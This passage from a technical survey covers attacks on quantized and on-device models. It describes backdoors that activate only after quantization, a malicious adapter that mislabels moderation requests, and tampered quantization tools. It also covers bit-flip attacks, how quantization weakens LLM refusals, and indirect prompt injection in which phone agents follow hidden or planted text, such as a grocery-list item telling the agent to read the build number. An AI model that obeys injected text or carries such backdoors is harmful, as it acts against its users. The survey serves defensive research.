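An attacker who publishes a model usually doesn't know how its users will quantize it. Dardini and colleagues therefore prepared attacks for 8-bit quantization and tried them with three 4-bit formats. The table gives the share of terms swapped:

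| Model | 8-bit, as the attacker expected | NF4 | INT4 and FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84% | 46% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | 6% |

NF4, INT4 and FP4 all use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether the attack survives. The attacker can also improve her chances by leaving the layers that represent words out of the repair. In the researchers' tests, this raised NLLB's share under NF4 from 46% to 72%, but M2M100's only from 5% to 7%.

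The low figures for M2M100 may partly reflect poor translation rather than resistance to the backdoor. Its translation quality under NF4 was only 8.6 in this test, compared with 35.4 for NLLB. Each result also comes from a single run. NLLB swapped 56% of terms at 8 bits in the first experiment and 84% in the second, which suggests that the exact percentages are unreliable.

The idea extends beyond language models. Huang and colleagues' survey of attacks on phones describes an earlier backdoor that exploits the standard 8-bit conversion for on-device models. It also describes an attack on the battery, in which someone alters the training data so that the model produces fewer zeros. The model's answers stay accurate, but a chip that saves energy by skipping zeros has to do more work. The attack may have no effect on a chip that doesn't skip zeros.

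### A malicious adapter for a trusted model

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specializes a free language model for one task. In November 2026, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, presented an attack in which the adapter is malicious but the main model is genuine. The developer tests the two together in full precision and then quantizes the main model. For an input x, a layer's output changes from

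Wx + BAx to Q(W)x + BAx

where W is the main model's weights, Q(W) their rounded version, and BA the adapter's contribution. The difference is the rounding error, (Q(W) − W)x. The attacker can calculate Q(W) − W at home because the main model is public. She trains the adapter to give the right answer without the rounding error and the wrong answer with it, but only for a chosen kind of input. For example, a content-moderation adapter could label requests about a controlled substance as safe, but only when the main model is quantized. The request doesn't need to contain any special mark.

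The attacker trains the adapter on several quantization methods at once, along with variations of their rounding errors. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked with five methods and with settings not used in training. Switching to a different quantizer, which stopped most of the attack on M2M100, is therefore not a dependable defense.

They propose testing the adapter with both the full-precision model and the exact quantized model that will ship, and repeating the test whenever the quantization settings change. Dardini and colleagues also conclude that testing the quantized models would have exposed every backdoor in their experiments. Such tests work only if they include inputs that trigger the backdoor, so a tester who never tries a message about enemy forces won't see the swap.

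### Searching for a backdoor and removing it

Developers can't test every input, so researchers have built tools that look for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest patch for each class that makes the model assign any picture to that class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, the model may have a backdoor for that class.

*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, December 2025) tested Neural Cleanse and four other detection methods on ordinary backdoors, which are already active in full precision. After 8-bit quantization, the overall detection rate fell from 20% to 0%, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. Detection was already poor before quantization, with two detections in ten attempts (five methods on two datasets). At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in a traffic-sign model but missed it in a model trained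 on CIFAR-10. The study covered only one type of backdoor.

A developer should search both the full-precision and quantized models for backdoors, because an ordinary backdoor may be easier to detect in the full-precision model. Someone who receives only an 8-bit file can't search the full-precision version.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, try to remove quantization-conditioned backdoors without finding them first. Their method, QVec, uses task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two sets of weights as a change in behavior that one can add or subtract. QVec calculates how rounding moves the weights, moves them in the opposite direction, and quantizes the result:

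W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

The number α controls the size of the correction. Suppose α is 1 and the model uses 4 bits. A weight of 0.350 would normally round down to 2/7, or 0.286, a change of −0.064. QVec raises the weight to 0.414 before rounding, so it becomes 3/7, or 0.429. A weight of 0.300 rises only to 0.314 and still rounds to 2/7. The correction therefore mainly affects weights that were far from the values they would normally round to, and the attacker's repair may have moved many of them to those positions.

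Yang and colleagues report that QVec reduced the success of such backdoors to nearly zero on image models at both 8 and 4 bits, with little loss of accuracy. It requires no retraining, but its procedure for choosing α favors the value that best suppresses the attack, which the developer can measure only with examples of the attack. Without them, she can check that the model is still accurate but not that the backdoor is gone. QVec also isn't designed for ordinary backdoors or for a compromised quantization tool.

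### A quantization tool that rounds the wrong way

A developer who starts with a clean model can still end up with a backdoored one if someone has tampered with the quantization tool. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, QURA. The attacker has to plant code in a quantization library or control a service that converts models for others. The developer then supplies the model and a few hundred sample inputs, which many such tools need anyway.

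Ordinary quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value, but QURA can round in either direction:

q = ⌊w / s⌋ + R

The brackets mean rounding down, and R is 0 or 1. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.300 is 2.1 steps from zero. A benign tool normally stores 2, while QURA may store 3, which the device reads as 0.429.

For each weight, QURA estimates which rounding direction would strengthen the backdoor and which would preserve accuracy. If the two agree, it rounds the weight that way. If they conflict, it favors the backdoor for a small share of the weights (3% in the 4-bit image models) and rounds the others to limit the loss of accuracy.

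On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a square covering about 3.5% of the picture. With 4-bit quantization, it worked on 88% of pictures for ResNet-18 and on nearly all pictures for VGG-16 and ViT. None of the three networks lost more than one percentage point of accuracy compared with ordinary quantization.

At 8 bits, the steps are about 18 times smaller, so the choice of direction matters less. The trigger worked on 35% of pictures for ResNet-18 and 61% for VGG-16, but on 99% for ViT. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the 8-bit ResNet-18 backdoor worked 95% of the time, but accuracy fell from 53% to 20%, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

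QURA calculates the pattern in the square from the victim's model, so the attacker can't freely choose it. Without this step, the 4-bit ResNet-18 backdoor worked only 3% of the time. An attacker who has planted code in a public library would therefore need some way to learn what pattern the code produced on someone else's computer.

Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine image models that Chen and colleagues attacked. When they adjusted the trigger to avoid detection, it flagged none. A developer who still has the original model can compare its weights with the quantized ones. Ordinary rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step. Larger changes are suspicious but don't prove an attack, because some legitimate tools also round weights away from the nearest value to improve accuracy. A more reliable check is to quantize the original model again with a trusted copy of the same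 tool and the same settings, then compare the two files.

Chen and colleagues cite real incidents to show that attackers target software tools. One attack on users of the Python programming language affected more than 170,000 people. In another incident, an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system in 2024. Neither incident involved putting a backdoor in a model through quantization.

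### Changing the model inside an app

Once an app is public, an attacker can unpack it, alter the model and put the app back together. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) did this without retraining the original model. They added a second, very small network that looks for a trigger, such as a warning icon on a phone screen, and a few operations that choose between two answers:

y = m × a + (1 − m) × b

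Here a is the attacker's answer and b is the original model's. If the small network detects the trigger, m is 1 and the app receives a. Otherwise m is 0 and the app receives b. An altered security camera could therefore recognize intruders normally but ignore anyone holding the trigger object.

The small network has 30,625 weights. To train it, the researchers pasted a few photographs of the trigger into ordinary pictures at different sizes and angles. They tested it on photographs from 30 people. The paper's 93.5% success rate includes pictures without a trigger that the network correctly ignored. The network found the warning icon in 89.3% of the pictures that contained one, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. Adding the network to five standard image models increased processing time by less than two milliseconds per picture and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.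 The researchers measured the delay on a server, so it could be longer on a phone.

The researchers then altered the models in 116 Android apps. They counted an attack as successful if the app still ran normally, as 54 did. Another 34 apps detected the repackaging. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the tool couldn't read the model or the model didn't process images.

Getting the altered app onto a victim's phone is harder. Android won't install it as an update to the original because the attacker can't sign it with the developer's key, so the attacker has to persuade the victim to install a separate copy. *DeepPayload* also mentions that an attacker on the network could replace a model that the app downloads over an insecure connection, and that a malicious app could replace a model kept in storage that other apps can write to.

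Comparing an altered model's structure with the original easily reveals an added branch. The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* changes only the weights, so it avoids this. Its trigger is an almost invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture. The pattern is harder to notice than a warning icon, but the attacker probably has to edit the digital picture to add it, whereas she can hold an icon up to a camera.

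TYPHON, which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, also rewrites selected weights. It builds a writable copy of the model, then calculates the new weights without training. The changes can make the model less accurate or add a backdoor while leaving ordinary answers largely intact. It is hard to find the few weights that matter among millions. *THEMIS*, by some of the same researchers, changes weights for a benign purpose, to add a hidden ownership mark to a model. THEMIS succeeded in 81% of 403 real apps, so developers can't rely on a read-only model format to prevent changes, although the figure doesn't measure how often TYPHON's attacks would succeed.

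A hash check can reveal both added branches and rewritten weights. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost always changes the hash. The developer signs the correct hash with a private key, and the device verifies the signature before loading the model. An attacker can remove this check from an app on her own phone, but on someone else's phone she would first have to get past the operating system's protections.

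The signature has to cover the rest of the app too, because Huang and colleagues describe an attack that changes the code that resizes or rotates pictures before they reach the model, without altering the model itself. A signature also doesn't help if the model was already malicious when the developer signed it. A developer who downloads a model with a quantization-conditioned backdoor, or unknowingly uses QURA, will put a valid signature on a backdoored model.

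### Flipping bits while the model runs

A device may load a correctly signed model and still run altered weights, because bits in its working memory can change by accident or through an attack called *Rowhammer*. Most working memory is DRAM, which stores bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. Reading the same rows repeatedly can disturb the charges in a neighboring row and flip some of its bits. The attacker needs a program on the device that can access memory close enough to the model, but doesn't need permission to change the model itself.

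Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue that quantization makes models more vulnerable to such attacks. They point out that a single flip can greatly change a 4-bit weight, while a flip in the fraction part of a 32-bit floating-point number hardly matters. But this compares one of the less important parts of the 32-bit number with the whole 4-bit number. A floating-point number also has a sign and an exponent, which sets its order of magnitude. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.3 when different bits flip:

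| Storage | Bit that flips | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.3 | Changes by 0.00000003 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest fraction bit | 0.3 | 0.425 |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 0.3 | About 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| 8-bit integer | Highest | 0.299 | −0.709 |
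| 4-bit integer | Lowest | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| 4-bit integer | Highest | 0.286 | −0.857 |

An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can wreck a floating-point model more easily than a quantized one. A single flip can change a floating-point weight to around 10³⁸, enough to overwhelm everything else in its layer, while an 8-bit weight stays between about −1 and 1. The scales in a quantized model are a similar weak point, because they are often floating-point numbers and changing one affects every weight that uses it.

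An accidental flip changes this weight by at least 0.25 for 8 of the 32 bits in floating point, 3 of the 8 bits in the 8-bit version, and 3 of the 4 bits in the 4-bit version. Each flip is therefore more likely to matter in a quantized model, but a quantized model also has fewer bits that can flip. If every bit in memory is equally likely to fail, a change that large would occur in this weight more than twice as often in floating point as at 8 or 4 bits.

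Attackers usually can't flip any bit they like. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of backdoors inserted with Rowhammer, only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from device to device. A model can still have many vulnerable bits. Ali and colleagues' bark classifier would occupy about 24 million bits at 8 bits per weight, and about 12,000 of them would be in vulnerable cells if those cells were evenly spread.

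The attack also flips bits that the attacker didn't intend to change. *ROBBIN* notes that one such flip in a floating-point exponent can ruin the model, which would expose a hidden backdoor. Quantization makes it harder to destroy a model through a single weight, but it may therefore help an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, because unintended flips do less damage.

The way a model is stored may affect its vulnerability to bit flips more than the number of bits per weight does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Single-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables*, looked for vulnerable bits in models compiled into machine code. A 2025 conference paper on the same kind of attack, whose abstract Security Boulevard (2026) reposted, reports that an average of 1.4 flips reduced 16 compiled models to random guessing. The 16 included quantized models, for which earlier attacks could need 23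 times as many flips. A plausible reason is that a compiled model contains instructions as well as weights, and a changed instruction can disrupt a whole layer however the weights are stored.

That experiment used DDR4, the kind of DRAM found in many desktop computers and servers. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics processors, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the weights. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have clearly demonstrated Rowhammer altering a model on a phone, camera or car computer. Phones contain DRAM, so the attack may be possible there. Many microcontrollers store their models in other kinds of memory, where Rowhammer doesn't work.

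A hash check when the model loads can't detect a bit that flips afterward. The device could repeat the check while the model runs, but rereading all the weights takes time and energy. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes DeepAttest, which hides a device-specific fingerprint in the weights and keeps a reference copy in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Another method scrambles the order of each weight's bits so that the attacker doesn't know which bit to flip. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes using performance monitors already built into the chip.

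Error-correcting memory can correct flipped bits before the model uses the data. It stores extra bits with each block of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This handles most accidental flips, but Rowhammer can flip more bits in a block than the code can handle, and many inexpensive devices lack this kind of memory. A device without it can regularly reload the model from a verified file, which removes accumulated flips from working memory but doesn't stop an attacker from causing new ones.

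## Language models that run on phones and other small devices

A language model can do more harm than an image classifier that returns a wrong label, because it writes text, answers questions and increasingly operates other apps. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but they can't see whether a model still refuses them once it runs on somebody's phone.

### What phones run in late 2026

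Many recent Android phones come with Gemini Nano, a language model from Google. It runs in a system service called AICore, which apps share, so they don't each need their own copy. By April 2026, Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices, according to Google (2026). Google based the next version, Gemini Nano 4, on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, two models that anyone can download. Google estimates that they need this much memory:

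| Version | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11.4 GB | 17.9 GB |
| 8-bit | 5.7 GB | 8.9 GB |
| 4-bit | 2.9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Mobile, with some layers at 2 bits | 1.1 GB | 2.5 GB |

The names E2B and E4B give "effective" sizes of 2 and 4 billion weights, which leave out large tables that the models use only to look up values. The 16-bit memory figure for E2B implies nearly 5 billion weights in total, after Google's 20% allowance for overhead is subtracted.

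Google reports that E2B generates 52 tokens per second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra's GPU. Robots and cars can run models of this size too, though not always quickly. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap board popular with robot hobbyists, E2B generates 8 tokens per second and takes 7.8 seconds to begin an answer. That may be acceptable for a robot that takes spoken orders but not for one that has to avoid people.

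Apple (2025) described an on-device model with about 3 billion weights and 2-bit quantization. The 2026 generation includes another 3-billion-weight model and, for Apple's most capable devices, one with 20 billion. The larger model stays in flash storage, and the device loads 1 to 4 billion weights at a time, depending on the request. Apple's overview of the 2026 models gives no bit widths.

Both companies use *quantization-aware training*, which simulates rounding during training so the model learns to work with rounded weights. People who compress a downloaded model themselves usually round its weights after training, and nearly all the safety measurements below are of models rounded this way.

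### What the provider no longer sees

According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. If the phone summarizes a private conversation, the text doesn't have to pass through a company's server, where a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. To read a million people's prompts, an attacker would have to break into a million phones instead of one data center. The model also works without a network. Huang and colleagues' *Securing LLMs in the Wild* lists data leaks and privacy law among the reasons organizations move language models onto their own hardware. However, the app that requested a summary can still upload it, and a device's radio emissions can reveal some of the words.

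This privacy also hides misuse from the provider. A provider that runs its model on a server might notice a thousand new accounts asking for versions of the same bank scam and block them. With a local model, the provider doesn't see the requests, so the safeguards have to be in the model or the phone's software.

*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three safeguards: safety training of the main model, safety examples in the adapters that specialize it for particular apps, and local filters that check both the prompt and the answer. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages. A filter can itself be a small language model. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a phone version of Llama Guard that has 4-bit weights and processes at least 30 tokens per second on an ordinary Android phone's CPU.

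Google also limits how much each app can use Gemini Nano and blocks apps from using it in the background. These limits make large-scale misuse harder, whatever the content. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for everything else about an app's safety.

Someone who downloads Gemma 4 and runs it in their own program doesn't get AICore's filters, and anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its safety training. Google can send a corrected Gemini Nano to phones through AICore, but it can't recall a downloaded copy of Gemma. The damage is somewhat limited because these models are less capable, and a person who wants help with a difficult crime would get more help from a larger one.

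### Does quantization weaken refusals?

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Some versions were in GGUF, a file format popular for running models locally, at roughly 2 to 8 bits. Others were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to quantize the weights.

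Ten of the versions scored about as well as the original or better on a measure of answer quality, but their refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. A developer who checked only quality could easily have shipped these ten. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. With the popular 4-bit GGUF format Q4_K_M, the refusal rate, as judged by another language model, changed by less than 3 points in every model.

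Kadadekar also tested truthfulness and bias. The study compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A good quality score is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model is still truthful or unbiased. Earlier measurements of bias in quantized language models also gave mixed results.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found much smaller changes, not all of them toward more harm. The study gave three models of 3 to 4 billion weights the same prompts before and after quantization. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points,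 so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

In another test, Kaya started each reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to a judge model. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was larger, at 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33 points. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

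The table adds results on jailbreak prompts from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*:

| Model | Method | Study | Change after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | Refusals fell 68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | Refusals fell 22.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Kaya | No significant change in compliance |
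| Llama 3.2 3B | Rounding to the nearest value, 4-bit | Kaya | Compliance fell 10.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | Kadadekar | Refusals fell 15.9 points |
| Gemma 7B | AWQ | *Preserving Fairness and Safety* | Safe answers rose 0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | *Preserving Fairness and Safety* | Safe answers fell 2.6 points |

The changes in the last two rows are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Gemma 7B's safety score was misleading after quantization with a method called SmoothQuant. The model gave no unsafe answers, but 99.8% of its answers were unusable.

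### Why the studies disagree

The two AWQ results for Llama 3.2 3B are hard to reconcile if all AWQ versions of the model are assumed to behave alike. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreak prompts, so the model may have failed one test and not the other. The two studies also used different AWQ files, and Kaya's experiments suggest that the choice of file can greatly affect the result.

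Kaya tested whether any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect. In one model, Kaya reversed the sign of every rounding error, so a weight of 0.300 that rounding had lowered to 0.286 became 0.314 instead. In other versions, Kaya shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

For Llama, the real errors lowered compliance by about 10 points, the mirror image raised it by 3.7, and the six random versions lowered it by 1.1 on average. The result therefore seems to depend on which weights move in which direction, and two 4-bit files of one model can behave differently. The evidence is only suggestive, because the mirror image's effect wasn't statistically significant by itself. The three versions with shuffled errors also lowered compliance by almost 5 points on average, so part of the effect may come from any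 disturbance of that size.

Developers can also end up with different files by using different calibration data, the sample text that methods such as AWQ use. *Q-resafe* (2025) compares the safety effects of calibrating with ordinary training text, with ten examples that emphasize obedience, and with harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models. They found that the best method varied at 4 bits, while methods that quantize groups of weights together did best at 2 bits.

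Quantization may do less harm to the safety of larger models. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that it raised the success rate of attacks on a 7-billion-weight model by 3.0 to 4.4 points but slightly lowered it for a 13-billion-weight model. Kadadekar's Llama results fit this pattern, since the 1-billion-weight model lost about three times as many refusals as the 3-billion-weight one. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-2, with 2.7 billion weights, lost 55 points under GPTQ, far more than the similarly sized Llama.

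The effect of pruning on safety also varies between models. Huang and colleagues suggest that pruning can remove weights that matter for refusals because those weights contribute little to ordinary language tasks. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that removing 20% of Gemma 2 2B's weights reduced its safety by at most 2%, but it found severe losses in some other small models.

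Some apparent changes are also due to chance. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit quantization changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, in both directions, without significantly changing the overall rate. A few examples of a quantized model answering prompts that the original refused are therefore weak evidence that quantization made the model less safe overall.

Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, but that would take E2B from 1.1 GB to 5.7 GB, which is a lot of memory for a phone. The alternative, as with image models, is to test each 4-bit file against its original. Testing general language ability isn't enough, because when Kaya applied only half the rounding error, that ability barely changed but the rate at which Llama complied with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kadadekar proposes a first check that needs little computation, which is whether a model's refusals still begin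 in the usual way. It flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of 45, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same versions.

None of this shows that Gemini Nano or Apple's models refuse less often than they should. Kaya's study didn't cover quantization-aware training, which could preserve refusals better because the model learns with the rounding in place. Google and Apple are in the best position to say whether it does.

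### When text on the screen becomes an instruction

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant to summarize a shared grocery list. Another person has added an item with instructions to look up the phone's build number and include it. The assistant opens the Settings app, finds the number and adds it to the summary. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an assistant treats text it was only supposed to read as if it were an instruction from its user.

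*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real Android phones. With MobileRun, a program that lets a language model operate a phone, the grocery-list attack succeeded in 90% of trials with each of two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. With another program, Mobile-Use, it succeeded in all five trials with Gemma and none with Qwen. A build number is harmless, but a real attacker could ask for a login code instead.

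The assistant often receives information about the screen that the user can't see. Both programs rely mainly on Android's accessibility tree, a description of the screen's text and buttons that screen readers for blind people also use. An app can put text in this tree without displaying it. Instructions hidden this way succeeded in 40% to 95% of trials, depending on the program and the model.

Across the eight kinds of attack the team tried on both programs, the average success rate in MobileRun was 80% with Gemma and 49% with Qwen. In Mobile-Use, it was 75% with Gemma and 15% with Qwen. The team ran only five trials of each setup, so small differences mean little. These models are also too large for most phones. Gemma 4 31B needs 17.5 GB even at 4 bits, and the researchers connected the phones to a computer. The results show that attacks can succeed when a model controls a phone, but not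 how often they would succeed against a phone-sized model.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed misleading text in reviews, comments and messages on 1,111 screenshots and asked five models for their next action. The attacks worked 28.9% of the time on a model with 8 billion weights and 23.0% of the time on a larger, related model with 32 billion. More realistic-looking text was no more or less effective, so a filter that looks for badly faked screenshots wouldn't help much.

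An attack can also change what an assistant chooses without diverting it from the kind of task its user requested. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) asked phone agents to choose among products, meals or trips, for example by finding the cheapest, and then added deceptive text or images to one option. In one comparison on screens from commercial apps, the manipulation caused the agents to choose the attacker's option in 45.8% of cases. The share of tasks in which they settled on any option also rose from 42.0% to 72.4%, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have concluded that the attack improved the assistant.

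### Limiting what an assistant can do

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose labeling each piece of text with its origin, so that the assistant can summarize a note but not follow instructions in it. They also want the software to compare every action with the original request. For example, if the assistant tries to open Settings while summarizing a grocery list, the software should block the action or ask the user to confirm it. They haven't tested these defenses. They tested giving the model screenshots alongside the accessibility tree, with mixed results. In MobileRun, this lowered Gemma's average attack rate from 89% to 62% in one mode but raised it from 85% to 90% in another.

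Labels on screen text would miss some attacks. MobileRun can store guides to operating particular apps, and when the researchers altered one, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials.

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when the model is fooled. An assistant that can't open Settings can't read the build number there, even if text in a note tricks it into trying. Engadget's *Google announces new Android AI features coming to the Galaxy S26* reports that Google initially limited a Gemini feature for multi-step tasks to certain food, grocery and rideshare apps, and that users can watch its progress and step in. Permissions will also matter more for Gemini Nano, since Google announced plans in April 2026 to let developers connect its new models to tools, possibly including ones that send messages or change a calendar.

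These measures work best when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task. They are much less effective against a seller who manipulates a shopping assistant, because buying the wrong product takes the same permissions as buying the right one. Hu and colleagues found that detectors, image processing and reminders in the prompt gave inconsistent protection, and that image processing sometimes made the attacks more successful. Asking the user to confirm the purchase helps only if the user can tell that a cheaper product was available. The assistant could show the next-best products and their prices, taken directly from the shop's data instead of the model's summary.

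## Protecting a model on hardware that someone else holds

A phone, camera or car has to run its model, so the device must undo any encryption or scrambling that the developer used to hide it. The device's owner can usually watch this happen. The developer can make the process harder to watch, move the secret steps into a part of the chip that the owner can't read, or accept that the model may leak and try to prove afterward who developed it.

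### Scrambling the model

*Obfuscation* rewrites a model so that it gives the same answers but is harder to understand. In their survey of attacks and defenses on phones, Huang and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, which renames a network's parts, hides its weights from standard tools, and adds layers and connections that don't affect the answer. It slows the model by only about 1%, but it increases memory use by about 20% and adds 3.2 to 59.8 MB to the app, which can be more than the size of a small model.

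Someone who runs the app under monitoring tools can still record what each operation does. To counter this, DynaMO pairs operations and changes their weights together. For example, it might double the output of one layer and halve it in another, so that each layer has the wrong weights but the pair gives the right result. With this method, the share of weights that an attacker could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, while memory use rose by 28.1%.

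That figure probably overstates the protection, because a thief doesn't need the original weights. If she copies both layers, the doubling and halving cancel out for her too. A working scrambled copy is also as useful as the original for designing adversarial examples.

NNSplitter, also in the survey, changes 0.002% of the weights and keeps the correct values in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Without those values, accuracy falls to 10%. In a network the size of Ali and colleagues' bark classifier, 0.002% is about 59 weights. A thief would have all the other weights and might repair the damage with a little training.

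### Tying the model to its app

MMGuard makes a model work only inside the app it came with. It adds an extra input to selected layers, and the layers calculate correctly only if that input is the right key. The app derives the key from its own signature and information about its owner. When the app starts, it also checks the model's hash, so an altered model won't load.

According to Huang and colleagues' survey, the automatic tool protected 37 of 43 apps. Starting the model took 50% to 69% longer, or 449 milliseconds on average, which a user would notice only at startup.

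MMGuard stops a thief who copies the model file into another app. But the code that produces the key and checks the hash is on the thief's phone, where she can study or change it. She may not need to, because Ren and colleagues' attack makes the original app run its own model and return the answers. MMGuard would probably not prevent this, since the original app would supply the correct key.

### Running the whole model in a TEE

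A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers stronger protection because not even the phone's operating system can read its memory. It doesn't stop anyone from sending inputs to the model and collecting the outputs, so the usual aim is to reduce an attacker's white-box access to black-box access, as if the model were on a server.

The traditional obstacle is speed, because a TEE typically has little memory and can't use the phone's graphics processor or neural accelerator. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown at up to 50 times. At that rate, the bark classifier would need about 750 milliseconds per photograph instead of 15.

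*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of running language models in Arm TrustZone, a TEE found in phone chips. Keeping a decrypted model in the TEE permanently leaves less memory for other apps, but loading and decrypting it for every request delays the answer. TZ-LLM overlaps loading with computation and adjusts the amount of protected memory as needed. It also puts a small driver in the TEE so the protected model can use the neural accelerator.

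Huang and colleagues' survey reports that protected inference took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than unprotected inference to produce the first token of an answer, and 1.3% to 4.9% longer to produce later tokens. After the first token, a phone that normally generates 50 tokens per second would generate about 48 or 49.

With overhead this low, the main difficulty is getting such a system onto phones. It has to work with the phone's accelerator, protected memory and model software, which an ordinary app developer doesn't control. The survey finds no widely adopted system that does this without extra work by the developer. A phone maker protecting its own model is in a much better position.

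TEEs also offer limited protection against physical attacks. TrustZone by itself doesn't encrypt working memory, so an attacker who opens the device may be able to read the memory chips. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe GuardiaNN, which keeps the data encrypted in those chips and decrypts it only in memory inside the processor. Power use and radio emissions can still leak information, and countermeasures such as masking add computation.

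### Splitting the work with an untrusted accelerator

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that newer hardware is starting to remove the limits on memory and speed, but that either few devices have this hardware or their accelerators are still hard to secure. Many researchers therefore put only part of the model in the TEE.

DarkneTZ protects the layers considered most sensitive, often the last ones, by running them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and runs the others outside it. TensorShield selects smaller pieces of the network to protect, which made it up to 25.35 times as fast as earlier TEE-based methods. The developer first has to measure the hardware, which took 23 to 85 minutes, and then identify the most important pieces.

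ShadowNet instead sends the heavy multiplications to the accelerator with disguised weights. The TEE keeps the secret needed to correct the results. In its simplest form, the disguise multiplies each column of the weight matrix W by a secret number and shuffles the columns:

W̃ = W D Π

where D contains the secret numbers and Π describes the shuffle. The accelerator multiplies the input X by W̃. The TEE then puts the results back in order and divides each one by its secret number:

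XW = (XW̃) Π⁻¹ D⁻¹

Suppose a layer has two inputs, with values 2 and 1, and three columns of weights:

| Column | Private weights | Secret number | Disguised weights | Accelerator's result | Result after the TEE divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 2 | 6, 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 5, −2 | 0.5 | 2.5, −1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | −1, 6 | 3 | −3, 18 | 12 | 4 |

The last column contains the correct answers. For example, the answer for column 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The accelerator never receives the private weights, and the shuffle hides which column is which. Real systems also disguise the input and check that the accelerator's results are correct.

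The method saves work because correcting the results takes little computation. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs needs 589,824 multiplications for each input vector, but the TEE needs only 768 divisions and some reordering to correct the result.

Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights far better. But the TEE would then have to subtract the effect of those numbers, which takes as many multiplications as computing the original layer. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-defeating. Any disguise that the TEE can remove with little computation needs some regular structure, which an attacker can look for.

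### How a public model gives the secret away

When a developer fine-tunes a public model on private data, an attacker can download the original and compare it with whatever the device exposes.

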